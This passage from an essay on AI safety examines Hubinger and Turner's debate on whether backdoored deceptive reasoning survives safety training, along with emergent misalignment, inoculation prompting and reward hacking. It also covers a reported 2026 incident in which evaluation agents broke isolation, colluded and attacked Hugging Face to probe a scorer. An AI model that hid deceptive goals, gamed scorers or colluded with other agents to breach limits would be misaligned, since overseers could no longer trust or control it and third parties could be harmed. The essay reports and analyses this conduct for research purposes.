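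In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger said these results "empirically disprove" the idea that training will naturally regularize deceptive reasoning away. Large models kept it, though small ones lost it. Alex Turner replied that the results show only that a model doesn't forget a directly trained backdoor when it is later trained on other behavior. Deceptive reasoning that arises by itself, because it serves some goal the model has, might be easier or harder to remove.

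Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was probably too strong, but still considered the results by far the strongest evidence available. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which stayed deceptive while safety training rewarded good answers and became more deceptive under adversarial training. Turner responded with a hypothetical experiment in which researchers train a model to reason kindly whenever it sees a trigger, then train it to be mean elsewhere, and the kind reasoning survives. Turner argued that few people would conclude from this that training can't remove aligned reasoning in general.

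Turner is right about what the experiment can establish, and it is also hard to use in the argument from simplicity. A model with a backdoor and a model without one can do equally well in safety training. If the first keeps its backdoor and the second never acquires one, where they end up depends on where they started. This is path dependence, which Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes to be low. The persistence of backdoors makes a schemer more worrying if one appears, but doesn't make training more likely to produce one.

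It also doesn't contradict the reversion that Soligo and colleagues observed. Their narrow model reverted because a solution with lower loss was available. A backdoor that never activates during safety training adds nothing to the loss, so only some weaker pressure, such as weight decay, would remove it. A few rounds of safety training may be too short for that to happen.

Later work answers part of Turner's objection. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with no trigger, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code. This dependence on cues arose from ordinary training on bad data and then good data, without anyone training it in directly. But the bad behavior still came from the data rather than from a model working out that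 it should pretend.

Such changes may also be less permanent or harder to undo than they look, depending on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but this was mainly due to a difference in response length. With length corrected for, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

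### What do misbehaving models pursue?

Carlsmith's prediction of schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximizing hydrogen, offers a different kind of test. He derives it from three assumptions: training selects very hard for simple goals, this selection favors schemers because their goals can be simpler, and the path training takes doesn't matter.

Emergent misalignment supports the prediction less than it first appears to. A model trained on insecure code ends up admiring Nazis, but insecure code and Nazis are both bad, and the model seems to have generalized along that similarity. What it learns also depends on how the training data present the behavior. In a method called inoculation prompting, researchers add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior acceptable, for example by saying that the user wants it. When Drake and Eberstadt did this with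 insecure code, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero. Such a statement should have much less effect on a learner that adopted the easiest goal to specify.

The protection isn't complete. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the added statement can bring the misalignment back, even when they mean the opposite of that statement. This result again ties the behavior to what the model saw in training.

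Experiments on reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, more closely resemble how companies train models. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Here too, the misbehavior grew out of something the training had rewarded. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment remained in some contexts after further training with human feedback. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

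The best-documented case outside such experiments occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how this happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been mistakenly given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

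A wish to satisfy the scorer is about as closely connected to training as a goal can be. It is closer to the motive of Carlsmith's reward-seekers, who want a high score on the current task, than to a schemer's. The match is imperfect, because some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Still, nothing in METR's account of the motive resembles an arbitrary goal like hydrogen.

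These cases count against Carlsmith's three assumptions taken together, but they don't show which one is wrong. Training might select only weakly for simple goals, the path training takes might affect the result, or goals that are prominent in training might be the simplest ones for a model to adopt. The cases also come from models that misbehaved visibly. A patient schemer that wanted hydrogen would have behaved well in all of these tests, so these cases are least likely to include that kind of model.
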